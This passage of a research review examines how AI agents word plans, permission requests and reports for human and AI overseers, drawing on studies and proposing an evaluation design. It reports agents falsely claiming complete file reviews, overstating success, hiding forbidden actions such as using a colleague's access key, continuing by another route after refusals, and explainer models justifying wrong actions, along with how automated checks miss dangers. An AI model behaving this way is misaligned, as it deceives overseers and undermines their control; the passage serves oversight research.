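Interviews and surveys help explain the approval rates because they reveal what people look at before they decide. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

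| What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Approve by default | 21% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 77% |
| Check unexpected requests more closely | 64% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |
| Sometimes cut short or skip the agent's reasoning | 42% |

People tend to overstate their own care, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower than reported. Most respondents look for particular kinds of action, such as deletion, that prompt them to slow down, and some said they look mainly at the command, its title or the file it names. An approval request to "delete the backup folder" gives them that cue, while a request to "free up disk space" leaves it out by describing the same action only by its purpose. Salerno and colleagues did not test different wordings,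 but their survey suggests that a vague request can make readers less attentive as well as withhold a fact from them.

Time pressure and familiarity weaken review further. One practitioner, who had three hours to deliver some work, said they read nothing and tested the result afterwards. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system that learned from the second practitioner's approvals might stop asking about the requests they no longer read.

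Findings differ on how often people watch an agent while it works. The developers Dhanorkar and Passi studied rarely did, and when they looked at the trace they mostly "eyeballed" it. But 10 of the 12 daily users whom Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* said they often watched. This may be because Dhanorkar and Passi's developers usually delegated small tasks and could check the result soon afterwards, whereas Pu and colleagues recruited people who often waited minutes for their agents.

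Most of Pu and colleagues' participants described the agents' traces as illegible, although one saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. A participant without a technical background said, "I basically trust it." Beginners had similar trouble in Shome, Krishnan and Das's (2026) *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, in which 31 people used two commercial agents for tasks such as planning a holiday. Some wanted only the final result and others wanted progress updates, but people in both groups struggled to find the important steps in dense logs where every entry looked alike. Shortening the log might help those who wanted only the result, while making the important steps stand out would help both groups.

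Pu and colleagues instead tried adding a second assistant beside the main chat to point out decisions the agent had made without being told to. In a test with 16 people, it helped them notice choices their instructions had left open, but it also increased their mental workload because they had to work out how each suggestion related to the main task. On the server, such an assistant might point out that the agent had chosen to delete rather than compress. The test did not measure whether people caught dangerous choices.

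Stakes and expertise also affected how closely people checked the work. One developer Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. That seems a sensible use of limited time as long as the developer can tell which work is serious. The interviews also suggest that people may check work less closely when they know less about it. A developer who had never used a certain library said they usually had to trust the model's use of it. The company's manager would likewise have to trust the agent's use of a storage command.

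The developers themselves had trouble choosing how much detail to put in their instructions. One gave the example of telling an agent to go from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent might hard-code the stop, when the developer wanted an adjustable setting for how long to stop. Too little detail left such gaps, but writing everything out could take more effort than the agent saved. Developers said they often couldn't tell in advance how much detail an agent needed.

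These accounts document people's habits better than the causes. Twelve of Dhanorkar and Passi's 17 participants worked for one company, and Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers who may have had strong views about permissions. People who say they skim traces because they are too long may be right, or they may skim because they trust the agent and give length as a more respectable reason. Designers may also choose the level of detail for reasons unrelated to risk. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* that it can depend on the device's screen space.

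### What a refusal covers

Even a careful refusal may not prevent the harm the overseer had in mind. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while debugging with an agent. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits they had tried to set. The agent may not have broken any rule, because refusing one command doesn't forbid other ways of achieving the same result. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

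The level of description therefore matters for the overseer's answer as well as the agent's request. If the manager refuses `rm -r /srv/backups/2025`, the agent could instead move the folder to temporary storage that the server empties every night. It would have obeyed the literal refusal, but the accounts would still be deleted. The instruction "Keep at least one copy of the accounts" would rule out both commands.

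## Tests of AI models as writers and readers of reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports in real coding sessions drift towards the plan and often claim outcomes that no logged action verified. But researchers studying these sessions can't choose the tasks, so they rarely know what a complete and accurate report would contain. In tests, they can give agents tasks whose full extent they know and compare the reports with the logs. They can also have AI models act as overseers by reading an agent's report or its commands and deciding whether something is wrong.

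### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. Nothing prevented the agents from finishing, since the tools worked and the files fitted within the amount of text each model could take in. The request also asked agents to explain the scope of their review. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

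The researchers counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. An AI judge then compared each report with the list of unread files. In 52.8 per cent of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the gap. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 per cent of incomplete runs ended in one of these two kinds of misleading report. Four of the models show how much the mix varied:

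| Model | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| Grok-4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |

An overseer who checked each claim of full coverage against the log would catch every misleading report by Claude Opus 5, but only 8 of the 62 by Grok-4.6. The other 54 made no such claim, so to catch them the overseer would have to notice that they omitted how much the agent had read.

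When an agent reports "I reviewed all the files", it makes a claim about every file, but an overseer can't tell from the sentence whether the agent skipped one file or most of them, or which ones. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. The word "reviewed" also doesn't specify how much of a file the agent read. In 17.8 per cent of the runs in which agents had seen some of every file, they covered less than half of the lines, yet an agent could still describe this as reviewing every file.

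On the company's server, the agent could likewise write "I checked all the backup folders for second copies" when it had never opened one of them. Unlike "I freed up disk space", that sentence would be false, but the manager couldn't tell by reading it. If the agent listed each folder with the location of its second copy, the manager would see a blank beside the accounts. The harness could also report which folders were checked, because the log already records which files the agent opened.

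Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files to measure what agents missed when they falsely claimed a complete review. Those agents missed 58 per cent of the defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen some of every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 per cent, but their readers knew that the review was unfinished. Most of the misses occurred because agents hadn't read all the relevant lines. Agents reported 83 per cent of defects when they had read them all and 2 per cent when they hadn't.

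Models read more thoroughly when they split the work among subagents, but their reports were no more honest. In 1,200 further runs, the researchers either required or forbade six of the models to use subagents. Models required to use them saw every file in a larger share of runs. But when their reviews were still incomplete, 83 to 100 per cent of the reports, depending on the model, didn't disclose the gap. A main agent that receives only summaries from its subagents may not know which files they skipped, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

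These rates come from demanding jobs. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, and they warn against applying the figures to all agents' work. They suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, which an agent can write without finishing a tedious job. Training against the problem may not be enough. OpenAI reported reducing false claims in an earlier model, o3, by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but its later GPT-5.6 models misled readers in 93.6 per cent of incomplete runs.

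### True steps and false results

Agents also write false reports about work they have really done. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, went back to the SWE-chat sessions and collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four types. Some claims belong to more than one:

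| Type of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the changes had gone to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The to-do list grew from 6 items to 14, when it had grown to 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | One audio component caused the silence, when no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The new version is running well, when the health check covered the old one |

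These shares are based only on errors that users noticed, so they may not hold for unnoticed errors. The researchers also checked 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions against the agents' records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37 per cent), and three or more in 57.

The overstated successes often began with steps the agent had really completed. Before writing "Done", the agent had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result to a repository. But the user had asked for the changes to appear in a particular pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project), which took its changes from a different repository. If the agent had named the repository it pushed to, instead of reporting only the outcome, the user would have had a chance to spot the mistake.

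In another case, an agent ran a program that looks for faults in code and then wrote "All clean". It had filtered the output down to a line stating that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

A more accurate report need not be much longer. After testing a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, one agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that the plugin passed the test with the stand-in and still needs to be checked with the real program. The reader then learns what the agent achieved and what to do next. The researchers haven't tested whether such wording changes readers' decisions.

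The researchers tested whether an AI model could find the false claims. Their detector gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a report and the record of the work that led up to it, and the model checks each claim for the four types of error. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims.

| Measure | Detector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
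| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for faithful claims and one for unfaithful ones. Even a strong model missed two in five unfaithful claims when asked the simple question, which is consistent with earlier studies in which AI judges were lenient. A list of specific errors to look for probably helped, but the two methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much. The researchers also scored the detector against their own annotations, and it may share some of the mistakes in them.

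A detector of this kind checks only the claims an agent makes, so it would pass "I freed up disk space" from an agent that had deleted the accounts. Yang and colleagues describe a related danger in training, where agents rewarded only for avoiding false claims can score well by saying less. They propose testing whether a scoring method can tell a faithful report from one that hedges so much that it leaves out real progress.

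### Instructions given just before the report

The easiest remedy would be to tell the agent to report honestly. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, compared several such instructions. Their agents used simulated tools, and some took actions they had read were not allowed, such as shutting down computers another team had reserved. The researchers returned each model to the point just before its report and had it write the report again after a different final message. They counted a report as false if it contradicted the log.

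The hardest cases were those in which the agent had acted first and then asked for permission as though it hadn't. With these cases, the messages had the following effects:

| Message before the report | Change in false reports, compared with a neutral request |
|---|---|
| A general reminder to re-check the report against the actions executed | Increased |
| The true activity log | From 80% to 71% |
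| A transparency instruction, Muse-Glimmer-30B | From 76% to 34% |
| A transparency instruction, Gemma-4 | From 84% to 75% |
| A transparency instruction, gpt-oss-20b | From 68% to 77% |

The models already had the facts, and the activity log helped only a little, so a shortage of information can't explain most of the false reports. The transparency instruction told the agent not to claim anything the record didn't support and to disclose whatever had failed or was not permitted. It more than halved false reports from one model and appeared to increase them from another. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss-20b rarely asked for permission after acting, so their figures are probably less certain than Muse-Glimmer's.

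The general reminder may have backfired because of how Fayyazi and colleagues counted false reports, though they don't establish the cause. They counted a report as false only if it contained a statement that contradicted the log, so a report that just left out a forbidden action was incomplete but not false. An instruction that leads the agent to write more about its own conduct can therefore turn an incomplete report into a false one. For example, a reminder to re-check the report might prompt the agent to add that it had checked everything, even if it hadn't.

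Something similar happened when the researchers asked for reports on a form with four headings, including one for limitations. In one session, gpt-oss-20b had used a colleague's personal access key without permission. When asked neutrally for a report, it said only that it had exported the sales figures. Given the form, it wrote under limitations that none of its steps had run into policy violations. In sessions where the agent hadn't asked for permission after acting, the form raised gpt-oss-20b's rate of false reports from 13 to 40 per cent but cut Muse-Glimmer's from 78 to 24 per cent. A company would therefore need to test an instruction on the model it uses.

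The overseer may do better to ask for a particular fact that the manager or the harness can check, such as "For each folder you deleted, give the location of another copy." An agent could still invent a location, but someone could look there and find nothing. A general instruction such as "Be accurate about what you deleted" invites the agent to say that it has been accurate.

### Explanations from a second model

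A company could also have a separate model explain what the agent did. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tried this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, using a simulated agent that adjusts electricity generation to match demand in Germany. At each step, the separate model received the agent's readings, its estimate of demand and its chosen action, and wrote one sentence explaining the choice.

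The researchers then picked steps at which the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction, even though its planner had a better option in the other, and had each model explain 20 of them. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 cases (80 per cent), and a Gemini model did so in 19 (95 per cent). The explanations gave correct figures but made the wrong action sound sensible by describing it as saving money, smoothing demand or following the forecast. Nearly any action has some respectable purpose, so a model that has to give a reason can usually find one.

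The wording of the request encouraged this. Raval and colleagues asked why the agent had chosen the action, which presumes it had a good reason, and told the model to concentrate on practical implications instead of the mathematics. They also showed the models only whether the agent had increased, decreased or held generation, not by how much. They describe their rates as upper bounds for this reason, and they didn't try a neutral question. They tested older models in a single setting and left no clear record of how they chose the cases, so the study is weak evidence of how often a current explainer would fail.

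Raval and colleagues propose making the explainer compare the action with the next-best alternative, though they haven't tested this. In the server example, the manager would ask whether the agent should have deleted the backups or compressed the log files, and what the company would lose in each case. To answer, the explainer would at least have to consider whether anyone could replace the accounts.

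### What Anthropic's automated check reads

AI models have done much better as readers of single commands. In the experiment in which paid testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers approved. Its success rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Of the 116 commands that the check allowed, testers refused only 6 and approved the other 110, so having these testers review whatever the check allowed would have added very little.

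The check doesn't rely on the agent's account of its work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version in which the software removed the agent's messages, its descriptions of its commands and everything the commands returned, leaving the check only the user's messages and the commands. Removing the agent's messages prevented the agent from causing a bad decision by, for example, writing that the user had implicitly approved an action. Instructions that an attacker had planted in a web page or file couldn't reach the check because the returned text was removed too.

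Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the returned text made the check worse at catching overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. The check missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the commands, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The most useful input therefore combined a broad description, the user's own words about the purpose, with a narrow one, the commands the agent was about to run.

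A bare command can still disguise its effect, so the check's instructions tell it to look beyond the surface. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check assesses what the script does. If the agent joins several commands together, the check treats them as one action. The check works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter has flagged. Anthropic tested the earlier version on three sets of actions:

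| Test set | Measure | Fast filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage made the check far less annoying, but it let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a project's recorded history.

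This is the mistake about consent that O'Neill warns against. A more detailed description of the command wouldn't correct it, because the check already had information about what the command would do. The user's instruction lacked the necessary detail. On the server, a check could likewise detect that the agent was about to delete the accounts and count "free up disk space" as permission, unless the manager had ruled out deleting anything that lacked a second copy.

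### Destinations and the state of files

The user's words and a command may still not show whether an action is safe. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The internal upload was routine, but publishing the report would have leaked it, and the automated check blocked that attempt.

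Many destinations are harder to judge, because a repository's name doesn't show who can read it. Anthropic therefore gave the check more facts. Before an agent sends code to a repository, the software now looks up whether the repository is public, private or one the company trusts. Before an agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, such as `git reset --hard`, the check receives details of the changes that would be lost. Anthropic also added rules about where each kind of information may be sent.

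The improvement followed tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After the changes, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the check now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Anthropic mainly credits the added context, but it introduced the facts and the rules together, so the test can't separate their effects. The 7 per cent also doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were deliberately malicious.

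Facts of this kind add information about the world that no wording of the command contains, but they don't make the description of the command broader or narrower. They come from the surrounding software, not the agent, so the agent can't leave them out or overstate them.

On the company's server, the earlier version could not have determined whether an agent that searched for a second copy of the accounts had found one. The software removed everything that commands returned, so the check would have received the search command but not the result. To settle this without trusting the agent, the harness would have to run its own search and attach the result to the delete command, much as it now attaches the state of unsaved work.

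### Single actions, whole tasks and many sessions

Judging one action well is different from keeping a whole task safe. *OSGuard* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate computers, has a separate part for each. In the first part, a model labels a proposed action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. An allowed action advances the task, while an unrelated action doesn't advance it but does no harm. An unsafe action risks consequences beyond what the task requires, such as exposing data or changing the wrong file.

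For the second part, the researchers took whole tasks from OSWorld, an existing collection, and kept the instructions but changed the computer's contents. A step that looked reasonable became unsafe, though there was still a safe way to finish. A version for the company's server would keep the instruction "free up disk space" and remove the second copy of the accounts. The delete command would be the same before and after the change, so a reader that judged only its text would have to give the same answer both times. Researchers can measure how much protection a second model adds by running these tasks with and without it checking the agent's actions.

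Some harms appear only across many actions. One click on an advertisement might be part of testing a website, but thousands might be fraud against the advertiser. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues from Anthropic's safeguards research team, introduces a way of monitoring AI systems in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries. A reviewer can then look for patterns first and open the detail afterwards. The post presents the method as early research with room to improve.

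A higher-level summary can reveal a danger that no single action shows. For example, a summary of the day could show that an agent had deleted both copies of the accounts, hours apart. But a summary could also hide a single disastrous action, because it tends to leave out one deletion among thousands of clicks. A company would probably need to check each action as it happens and also use summaries to find patterns afterwards.

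### Human and AI readers

The level of detail that suits a person doesn't necessarily suit an AI reader. A manager who has to read three hundred commands will probably lose concentration, but Anthropic's check was as accurate late in a session as it was early on, so it is reasonable to give a model the full list of commands that would be too much for a manager. Some text should still be left out for an AI reader, because the agent's explanations made Anthropic's check less accurate. The purpose is to remove arguments that might sway the model's judgement, rather than to save attention as it is for a manager.

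Human and AI readers both need to know the circumstances of a command, which the command alone doesn't show. Both may also do better with something specific to look for. GPT-6 Astra found more false claims when it had a list of error types, and the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved fewer bad requests when the screen showed the user's rule and the history of the work.

One event could therefore produce two texts. The automated check would receive the manager's original instruction, the exact command and the result of the harness's own search for copies. The manager would receive a short request naming the action and its consequence, such as "Delete last year's backup folder, the only copy of the accounts". If the agent wrote the request, the check could compare it with the command and the search result before the manager saw it.

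The evidence for this division of labour is indirect, because none of these experiments gave people and models the same action at several levels of detail. Anthropic's comparison with its testers used only bare commands, so it shows which reader did better at that level but not at others. Its comparison of inputs varied how much of the session the check received, not how broadly the action was described. None of these studies tested whether a model given only "free up disk space" would ask what the agent meant to delete.

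## How to evaluate the level of detail in reports

Researchers have tested summaries, approval screens and single commands on overseers, but they have rarely changed the level of a description while keeping everything else the same. They could do this by describing the same set of plans at several levels and counting how many dangerous plans readers stop at each level. The results would help a company work out whether the savings from a format justify the time spent reading it.

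### One plan in four formats

The researchers would start with a fixed set of plans for realistic jobs and plant a risky step in some of them. They would then write up every plan in four formats. For the disk-space task, these might be:

| Format | What the manager reads |
|---|---|
| Goal | "Free up disk space." |
| Middle-level steps | "Measure the folders, compress old logs, delete old backups, check the free space." |
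| Commands | Every command in order, including `rm -r /srv/backups/2025` |
| Steps with risky ones expanded | The same steps, except "delete last year's backup folder, the only copy of the accounts" |

All four texts are accurate, but only the last contains the fact that makes the deletion dangerous. If its readers did best, that might be because of the extra fact rather than the level of detail. To reduce this problem, the researchers could give every reader the same list of the company's files, showing where each copy is. Someone reading the commands could then look up the folder and find that it has no second copy. Someone reading the goal couldn't, because the text doesn't name a folder, but that disadvantage does come from the level of detail. Developers face a similar gap in real work. One developer interviewed for *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, described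 their main blind spot as "whether the right context was set".

Each risky plan also needs a harmless version with the same commands but a file list that shows a second copy of the accounts. Rejecting the harmless version counts as a false rejection. Without these harmless versions, a reader who rejected every plan would appear to be a perfect overseer.

A language model could draft the middle-level texts. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) includes a prompt for summarizing an agent's key actions at a high level without assessing risk or guessing at the agent's motives. Researchers would need to delete the prompt's line about whether the agent sought confirmation for sensitive actions, since it hints at danger. They should also have at least two people edit each format, because in the Minecraft study one clumsy sentence made a whole level of detail look bad.

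If half the readers are storage engineers and half are office managers, the planted risks should include both technical problems and problems with the accounts. An engineer could spot a command that wipes the wrong disk but overlook the accounts, while a manager might do the reverse.

To test the effect of the number of requests, an evaluator would show some readers a risky plan after five others and some after fifty. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub. They approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in their earliest reviews and 42.4 per cent in their latest, and wrote 22 per cent fewer comments per review. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. Reviewers may have grown careless, but the agents may also have improved, and we can't tell which from records of ordinary work. Using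 fixed plans in random order would rule out improvement in the agents as an explanation for a rise in approvals.

### What to measure

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that success means appropriate delegation, verification and intervention, not just approval. An evaluation of reports should therefore measure how often readers refuse risky plans and how often they refuse the harmless twins. Researchers should also ask the reason for each refusal. If a manager refuses a plan that includes log compression and a deletion, but objects only to the compression, the deletion is stopped for now, but the agent could drop the compression and resubmit the deletion.

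The experiment should also measure reading time by how long the text is on screen, rather than by the delay before a review. Yu and colleagues found that the median delay rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours even as comments fell, probably because submissions waited longer in a queue.

Confidence when wrong is the average confidence of readers who approved a risky plan. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports an experiment with AI-written explanations in which people's confidence in their wrong answers rose from 3.46 with no explanation to 3.90 with the fullest one. But confidence also tracked accuracy better with the fullest explanation. Researchers should report both confidence when wrong and how well confidence tracks accuracy, since either alone would be misleading about the format.

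The risky plans in an evaluation also have to be rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images had one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. A study in which half the plans are risky will probably overstate how well overseers catch them at work.

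The experiment needs many readers when risky plans are rare. If one plan in 50 is risky, a person who reviews 50 plans provides a single test of detection. The researchers would need about 170 readers per format to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 50 per cent from one of 65 per cent.

### Separating level from length and flagging

Listing commands usually takes more words than stating a goal, and length itself affects readers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely an AI model's answers to test questions were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers could detect this because they tested three lengths at each of three degrees of expressed certainty.

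The same approach would work for plans. Researchers could choose some jobs that need only six commands, and pad the goal with true but harmless background about the server until it is as long as the commands. If readers of the commands still caught more dangers than readers of the goal, length could not be the reason. Researchers cannot completely separate length from level of detail for large jobs, because three hundred commands do not fit into forty words unless most are left out.

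Expanding a step also draws attention to it. A reader might notice that one step is longer than the rest and refuse it without understanding why. To separate the effect of attention from that of the explanation, the researchers would add one version that marks "delete old backups" with "check this step" but explains nothing, and another with both the mark and the explanation. They would also expand some harmless steps in every plan, so that extra length didn't always signal danger. *Errors in visual search* offers a precedent, in which people looking for a letter T among Ls took longer but missed fewer Ts when the display highlighted the position of every letter, even though this didn't single out the T.

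Some of the reports used in an evaluation should expand the wrong step. Kunar showed untrained volunteers 1,000 breast scans, 100 of which contained a cancer. A computer's red box marked the cancer in 60 of these, marked the wrong place in 20 and was absent in 20. Earlier experiments of this kind found that correct boxes helped, but people missed many more cancers when the box was wrong or absent. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses the possibility that wrong cues might also make people stop searching sooner. In Kunar's study, volunteers missed fewer cancers overall if they searched each scan before the boxes appeared. When the boxes were optional, volunteers used them in only 34 per cent of trials, which suggests that readers may often miss important details if they have to open them.

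The number of expanded steps also matters, because a plan that expands every step may not draw attention to any of them. In *The impact of hyperlinks on reading text*, readers were less likely to skip a word when it was the only coloured one in the sentence, but not when several words were coloured.

AI readers may respond more to the tone of a warning than to its content. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested models on actions that would violate a litigation hold, a legal duty to preserve documents. Deepseek-v4-pro held back every time when given an explicit warning, but never when given a factual description of the same hold. GPT-5.4 held back 95 per cent of the time with the warning and 48 per cent with the description, and Gemini 3 Flash 43 and 14 per cent. There were only seven cases, and only deepseek-v4-pro's difference was statistically significant. Still, the expanded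 steps should use plain facts such as "the only copy of the accounts", and any warning should be tested separately.

Existing studies already supply most of the parts:

| Part of the experiment | Existing example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions in neutral wording | Yan | One level of description, with 7 of 18 actions unrequested |
| Different content, same number of requests | Hossain and colleagues | Half the requests were bad |
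| A planted danger early or late in a session | Anthropic | Single commands only |
| Readers with different expertise | Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code only |
| Length varied separately | Steyvers and colleagues | Answers to questions, not plans |
| Correct, wrong and missing flags | Kunar | Medical images |
| Confidence when missing an error | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 participants |

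### What a format is worth

A format that helps overseers catch more dangers may still be a bad choice if it takes too long to read or leads them to refuse good plans. A simple baseline is an overseer who approves everything unread. This baseline is realistic, since 80 of the 290 reports of trouble with agents and files examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

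Let p be the share of plans that are risky, B the benefit of a good plan and L the loss from a risky one. Approving everything unread is worth (1 − p)B − pL per plan. Now suppose the overseer reads each plan at a cost of t, refuses a share d of the risky ones and wrongly refuses a share f of the good ones. The value becomes (1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)L − t. Subtracting the baseline gives the value of the format:

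`V = p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × B − t`

The three terms are the losses avoided, the benefits lost through false rejections and the time spent reading, and they all have to be in the same units. If the benefit of a good plan is B = 1, a loss of L = 30 cancels the benefit of thirty good plans. If a good plan saves half an hour of work, L = 30 means 15 hours, and a reading time of t = 0.10 means three minutes.

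In this invented example, the detection rate for commands is close to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, and the other rates are guesses:

| Format | d | f | t | V if p = 0.02, L = 30 | V if p = 0.0002, L = 30 | V if p = 0.0002, L = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.000 | −0.030 | 0.000 |
| Commands | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.045 | −0.129 | −0.046 |
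| Expanded steps | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.142 | −0.246 | 0.140 |

If one plan in 50 is risky, expanded steps avoid losses of 0.02 × 0.65 × 30 = 0.39 per plan. Subtracting 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098 for false rejections and 0.15 for reading time leaves V = 0.142. Commands avoid losses of only 0.084, which is less than the amount subtracted for reading them. The goal has almost no value, since its readers catch few dangers but also spend little time. The guess of 0.65 doesn't need to be exact, because V for expanded steps stays positive as long as readers catch more than about 41 per cent of risky plans.

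When only one plan in 5,000 is risky, all three formats are worse than approving everything unread, and expanded steps are the worst, with a net loss of about 2,460 units over 10,000 plans. But suppose an automated check picked out 100 of those plans, including both risky ones. Among those 100, p would again be 0.02, and expanded steps would again be worth 0.142 per plan. This favours reserving detail for plans that are likely to be risky. The check has to be reasonably selective, because with these numbers expanded steps are better than approving everything unread only if at least 1.3 per cent of the plans people see are risky. One simple rule would be to select actions that are hard to undo. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether an action is recoverable, and adding stronger warnings or a second confirmation when it isn't.

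Because the formula multiplies p by L, a danger a hundred times rarer justifies about as much reading if the loss is a hundred times greater. If one plan in 5,000 is risky, expanded steps are worthwhile once L exceeds about 1,920. At half an hour per good plan, that is 960 hours, and losing the only copy of a year's accounts could plausibly cause a company that much work.

Yan's study provides real data that could be used in the formula. For people who reviewed every action, d was 0.60 and f was 0.06, and each decision took about eight seconds. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so d would probably be lower in everyday work.

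The example also assumes that someone always expands the right step. If h is the share of risky plans in which this happens, and readers catch only 20 per cent of the others, then:

`d = h × 0.65 + (1 − h) × 0.20`

With h = 0.5, d falls to 0.425 and V to 0.007, so expanding the wrong step half the time removes nearly all the benefit.

Finally, the formula assumes that the agent does what its plan describes. A developer interviewed for *Waypoint* had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of its work. Another developer barely reviewed the finished code because they had already read the plan. A very readable plan could therefore lead overseers to check the finished work less, a drawback that V doesn't include.

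### AI judges in place of human readers

Testing dozens of formats on hundreds of people would be slow, so researchers may want AI models to do some of the reading. How accurate a model should be depends on its job. A model that checks whether a text names the folder the agent will delete should be as accurate as possible, but one that stands in for a busy manager should miss what managers miss. For example, a model that stopped nearly every dangerous command would be too accurate to stand in for Anthropic's testers, though it would be an excellent safeguard.

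In either case, people should judge a random sample of the same texts, and researchers should compare the errors for each format separately. A judge as lenient as the one Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to set aside could make a vague format look safe.

Human judgements aren't a perfect standard either. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025), a paper on misleading language in AI models, checked its AI judge against 1,200 people in one study and 300 in another. The judge matched the majority on 70 to 90 per cent of items, depending on the type of misleading language, but the people often disagreed with each other. When at least 80 per cent of them agreed, the judge matched them every time. Anyone validating a judge should therefore also report how often people agreed, because high accuracy on easy cases is weak evidence of accuracy on disputed ones.

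An AI judge's average agreement with reference ratings can improve even when the judge has stopped producing ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One version deleted all the scoring criteria. The judge's answers then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the program chose this version as the best. Testing the judge on the matched twins would reveal this failure, because the risky plan and the harmless one would get the same rating.

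### When approval shapes the wording

In the experiment, researchers choose the wording. At work the agent usually chooses it, and its training may have rewarded it for getting approval. Suppose an agent earns one point for each approved plan. Its average reward is then:

`reward = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f`

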